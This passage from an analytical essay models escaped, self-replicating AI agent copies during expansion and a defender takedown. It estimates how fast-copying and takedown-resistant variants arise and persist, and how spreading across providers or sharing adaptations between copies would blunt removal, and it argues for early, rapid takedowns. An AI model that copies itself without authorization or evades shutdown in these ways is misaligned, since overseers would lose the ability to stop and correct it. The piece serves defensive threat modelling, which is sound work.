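No published model of AI populations seems to combine an expansion, a takedown and the chance loss of new variants. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) comes closest. It models competition between AI variants and includes chance, but keeps the population size constant. In one example, a variant that often makes unauthorized copies leaves twice as many offspring as the common version and starts at 10% of the population. Within two generations, the average chance of unauthorized copying rises from 6% to 16%, although no individual agent has changed.

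*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from a standard biological model that tracks each type's proportion of the population, regardless of the population's size. Rare variants can't die out by chance in such a model. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) let the number of agents rise and fall, but their agents have no inherited differences for selection to act on.

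The calculations below therefore only illustrate how the effects combine. Their rates are assumptions, chosen so that the population doubles about every four days while it grows.

### Thirty days of growth, twenty of takedown

Suppose 100 copies escape. Each makes new copies at a rate of 0.20 per day, or one every five days on average, and disappears at a rate of 0.02 per day. After 30 days there are about 22,000 copies. Defenders then raise the removal rate to 0.50 per day for 20 days. The remaining copies still have plenty of machines to move to, so they keep copying themselves at the old rate. About 55 copies are left on day 50.

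Stopping the integral in Uecker and Hermisson's survival formula at day 50 gives the chance that a line started by a single copy still exists then. The table compares ordinary lines with two kinds of advantageous variant. One copies itself 10% faster throughout (b = 0.22), and the other halves its losses during the takedown (d = 0.25) but is otherwise ordinary.

| Type of line | Starts on day 0 | Starts on day 10 | Starts on day 25 |
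|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Fast copier | 44% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Takedown-resistant | 87% | 74% | 22% |

An ordinary line that starts on day 0 is about 66 times as likely to last until day 50 as one that starts on day 25, because the early line has 30 days to spread before the takedown and the late one has five.

A line that survives to day 50 has not necessarily established itself. All three types shrink during the takedown, so every line would die out if the takedown continued indefinitely. If the takedown stopped on day 50 and the old growth rates returned, an ordinary line from day 0 would have a 23% chance of lasting permanently, nearly the same as its chance of reaching day 50.

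However, the population is 90 times larger on day 25 than on day 0, so 90 times as many new lines start. Multiplying 90 by the 0.4% chance (0.365% before rounding) gives 0.33, compared with 0.24 for day 0, so slightly more surviving ordinary lines start per day late in the expansion than at the beginning.

The next table gives totals for the whole expansion. U is the chance that a new copy carries the variant, so 110U means 110 surviving lines multiplied by that chance.

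| Days | New copies | Surviving ordinary lines | Surviving fast copiers | Surviving resistant lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 561 | 57U | 110U | 451U |
| 10–20 | 3,394 | 64U | 118U | 1,818U |
| 20–30 | 20,534 | 66U | 101U | 3,886U |

(For the ordinary lines, U is the chance of a change that has no effect on copying or removal.)

### The case for an early window

The first ten days produce only 2% of the new copies but a third of the fast copiers that last until day 50. A change that makes an agent copy itself faster is therefore much more likely to last if it appears early.

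Early lines also have a much larger share of the population by day 30. A fast copier that appears on day 0 and survives until then has about 440 copies, or 2% of the population, while one that appears on day 25 has about three. Both lines grow at the same rate after that, so the later one would not catch up. If the escape began with ten copies instead of 100, an early variant's share would be about ten times larger.

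A large line also has more chances to improve again. The fast copier from day 0 makes nearly 500 further copies before the takedown, while the one from day 25 makes about two. Any of these copies might carry a second useful change.

Expansion also favors fast copiers, whose ratio to ordinary copies rises by 82% over the 30 days, while the resistant variant gains no advantage. If the takedown never came, or came too late to matter, fast copiers from the first days would probably take over.

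This argument is sound, but it shows only that a fast copier is hard to catch if it appears early. It does not establish how likely one is to appear.

### The case against

With U = 0.0001, the first ten days have about a 1% chance of producing a fast copier that lasts until day 50. For a 50% chance, one in 160 new copies would have to be a fast copier. Nobody knows whether U could be that high.

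Most lines also survive the expansion, including those that copy themselves slowly. An ordinary line that starts on day 0 has a 90% chance of surviving to day 30, compared with 91% for a fast copier and 89% for a variant that copies itself 10% more slowly. A trait's presence in a large escaped population would therefore be poor evidence that it had helped its carriers spread. Even after the takedown, the slow copier has an 11% chance of surviving.

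The takedown then favors resistance much more strongly than fast copying. Halving the losses multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 148 in the 20 days of takedown, while the faster copying rate multiplies the ratio of fast copiers to ordinary copies by only 2.7 over all 50 days.

This lets variants that appear later catch up quickly. If a fast copier from day 0 and a resistant variant from day 25 both survive to day 50, the fast copier has about 3.4 copies on average and the resistant variant has 4.1. After ten more days of takedown, the resistant line would be roughly ten times as large as the fast copier's, though both would be shrinking.

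Resistant variants also benefit from an early start. One that appears on day 0 and survives has about 94 copies on day 50, well over half of all the copies left. But only 7% of the surviving resistant lines start in the first ten days, while 63% start in the last ten. Resistant variants have a decent chance of surviving even if they appear late, so their number depends mostly on how many copies can produce them.

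In this scenario, the early expansion is a good time for a fast copier to appear, but it doesn't decide which variants take over. The takedown has more influence on which traits are common at the end, and the variants it favors mostly arise when the population is large.

### Changing one assumption at a time

#### A takedown on day 10

If the same 20-day takedown begins on day 10, it hits a population of about 600 and leaves one or two copies on average, with a 41% chance of leaving none. A fast copier from day 0 has only a 1.5% chance of surviving it, down from 44%, because it had too little time to multiply. A resistant variant from day 0 still has a 40% chance.

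So an early takedown mostly removes the early chance for fast copiers to establish. Any variant that survives the takedown is probably either resistant or lucky. The whole expansion produces about one-sixtieth as many surviving resistant lines as in the original scenario.

#### A long plateau

If instead no takedown comes and the population stays at 22,000 from day 30, how fast late variants accumulate depends on the turnover of copies. If copies still appear and disappear at a rate of 0.20 per day, about 15 days of plateau produce as many fast copiers that establish as the whole expansion did. If both rates fall to 0.02, producing that many takes about 150 days.

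The early variant still has its head start. At the higher turnover, a fast copier from day 0 stays about 40 times as common as an equally fast one that arises on day 30. A variant with twice the advantage would need about 215 days to catch up. The early variant needs about 195 days to reach half the population, and with U = 0.0001, another fast copier establishes about every 25 days during that time.

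An early variant therefore wins if later ones are no better, and probably loses if much better ones are available and the plateau lasts for many months. A long plateau gives the early window more influence on each variant's share than it has in the original scenario, but also gives stronger variants time to overtake the early one.

#### A variation rate near zero

If U is one in a billion, the roughly 24,000 copies made during the expansion would almost certainly include no new advantageous variant. Whether the window is early or late would then be irrelevant, and only differences among the 100 founders could matter.

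Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, takes this possibility seriously because exact copies of a model's weights can't evolve. Hintze built small language models that can't copy their weights. Instead, each model wrote a text, or "genome", that trained the next model, and copying errors in the text became mutations.

In the simplest version, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies of their parents. The other 17 had errors, all of them fatal because nearly any random change breaks a computer program. So U can be zero even when the error rate is high. When Hintze added comments that the program ignores, one harmless error appeared and was passed on to all the offspring checked.

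Selection in these experiments also tended to reduce the mutation rate, and Hintze points out that a language model, unlike an organism, could lower its own mutation rate to zero. But the experiments used tiny models in an artificial setting, so they provide little evidence about agents that edit their own prompts and notes.

#### Changes sent to every copy

If a change that speeds up copying appears in one agent on day 25, it has a 0.6% chance of lasting until day 50. If that agent sends the change to 500 others, and their fates are independent, the chance rises to 94%.

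Sharing would matter even more during the takedown. Suppose that five days after it begins, the copies work out how to halve their losses, and all of them adopt the change. About 2,300 copies would be left on day 50, rather than 55 copies. Every copy would have a change found after the expansion, even though no line had taken over from another.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about speed. In its model, a population must adjust its behavior after its environment changes. Natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the individuals with the best behavior start out rare. When individuals also learn and pass on what they learn, the delay no longer depends on that starting number. Adaptation is faster still when agents generate several versions of themselves and keep the best one, if learning is effective enough.

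They also found that searching harder makes things worse if the agents judge their versions by the wrong standard. Rogue agents might do this because copying speed is easy to measure, while the chance that defenders will find them next month is not. The agents might then all adopt a change that makes them copy faster but also makes them easier to catch.

A change can spread between existing agents through updates, but also through the text they exchange, which leaves their weights unaltered. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models harmful behavior that spreads through text, much like an infection. The number of agents with such a trait can grow even while the population shrinks. Whether it does depends on contact and recovery rates, which the paper has not measured.

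With effective sharing, the early expansion hardly matters. What matters is when someone finds a useful change and how many copies can receive it.

#### Removal by provider

All the figures so far assume that copies disappear independently. That assumption would be wrong if every copy relied on the same closed commercial model, as in some of the self-replication tests in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). If the company that runs the model cut off their access, early and late variants would disappear together.

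Suppose instead that copies are spread evenly over ten providers, and nine of the providers remove all their copies on day 30. If each line stays with one provider, a fast-copying line that starts on day 0 has a 9.1% chance of surviving, and one that starts on day 25 has a 9.4% chance. The early line has hundreds more copies, but they don't protect it because they are all with the same provider. Far more lines start late, so most of the surviving lines are late ones.

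If new copies land on providers at random, the early line's chance rises to 89% and the late line's to 23%. How much an early start helps therefore depends on whether lines spread between providers. A variant that spreads to new providers more readily would have an advantage that neither of the traits above captures.

### When to start a takedown, and how fast

The timing of a takedown affects both how many copies defenders have to remove and how many variants have had a chance to arise. If all copies are ordinary and the removal rate is 0.50, defenders who start on day 10 need about 21 days to have an even chance of eliminating every copy. If they start on day 30, they need about 33 days, so each day of delay adds roughly 0.6 days of work.

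The second effect is larger. The next table gives the chance that the population survives because of a new resistant variant, assuming that the takedown continues until the common version is gone, the variant has no effect before the takedown, and U = 0.0001.

| Removal rate per day | Effect of the variant | Takedown starts on day 10 | Takedown starts on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Halves its losses | 5% | 89% |
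| 0.50 | Halves its losses | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | Avoids the takedown entirely | 8% | 97% |
| 1.00 | Avoids the takedown entirely | 6% | 93% |

The first two rows show that a weak takedown can shrink the common version while a variant grows. At a removal rate of 0.30, the common version shrinks by about 10% per day, so the takedown would look successful. But a variant that halves its losses disappears at only 0.15 per day and still copies itself at 0.20, so it grows. The same happens at any removal rate between 0.20 and 0.40. Above 0.40, both versions shrink.

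A faster takedown helps much less against a variant that avoids it completely. Doubling the removal rate on day 30 only lowers the chance of rescue from 97% to 93%, because most of the variants that could rescue the population already exist by then. Starting 20 days earlier instead lowers it to 8%. These percentages depend heavily on U, but for any U, starting on day 30 rather than day 10 gives the population about 40 times as many chances to produce a successful variant.

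Crawley and Tanaka suggest another reason to act early. Their agents cooperate to break into new machines, and larger groups succeed more often. The population grows if it is above a critical size, but below that size losses outpace additions and it declines on its own. Ecologists call this a *strong Allee effect*. In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to keep up with its losses. Because cooperation improves the odds only slightly each time the group doubles, the critical size is about 460.

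By their formula, doubling the loss rate in that example would raise the critical size to about 1.7 million. If real populations behaved like this, even a moderate takedown could push a growing population into decline without anyone having to find the last few copies. But it's very uncertain whether they do. The model leaves out limits on available machines, and Crawley and Tanaka say that it doesn't establish whether any current population is near such a threshold. The published data they found on cooperation in cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

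This assumes that defenders can impose a removal rate on the whole population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, warns that once copies run on many organizations' systems, no party has the authority to shut them all down. A real takedown would probably be fast on some hosts and hardly noticeable on others. Ordinary copies would survive where removal was slow, and could go on producing variants there.

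New escapes could also undo a successful takedown. Cadotte considers an authorized population that keeps growing and occasionally produces an unauthorized copy. Even if defenders ensure that every unauthorized line eventually dies out, the average number of unauthorized copies still grows without limit because new lines arrive faster and faster. Each escape would begin another early expansion, so defenders would have to prevent new escapes as well as remove existing copies.

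The advice to start takedowns early is the firmest of these conclusions. It holds for fast copiers and for resistant variants, at any U above zero, and whether or not copies cooperate. It is weaker if some escaped copies are already resistant, because an early takedown then can't prevent the variant from arising, although it still leaves fewer copies to deal with. It could fail if a hasty first attempt missed most copies and they learned from it what to avoid. Nobody has tested experimentally how likely that is.

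Removal has to be fast enough that the populations of partly resistant variants shrink too. The rate required depends on how resistant those variants are, which defenders wouldn't know in advance. If copies can share what they learn, faster removal also leaves them less time to find a defense.
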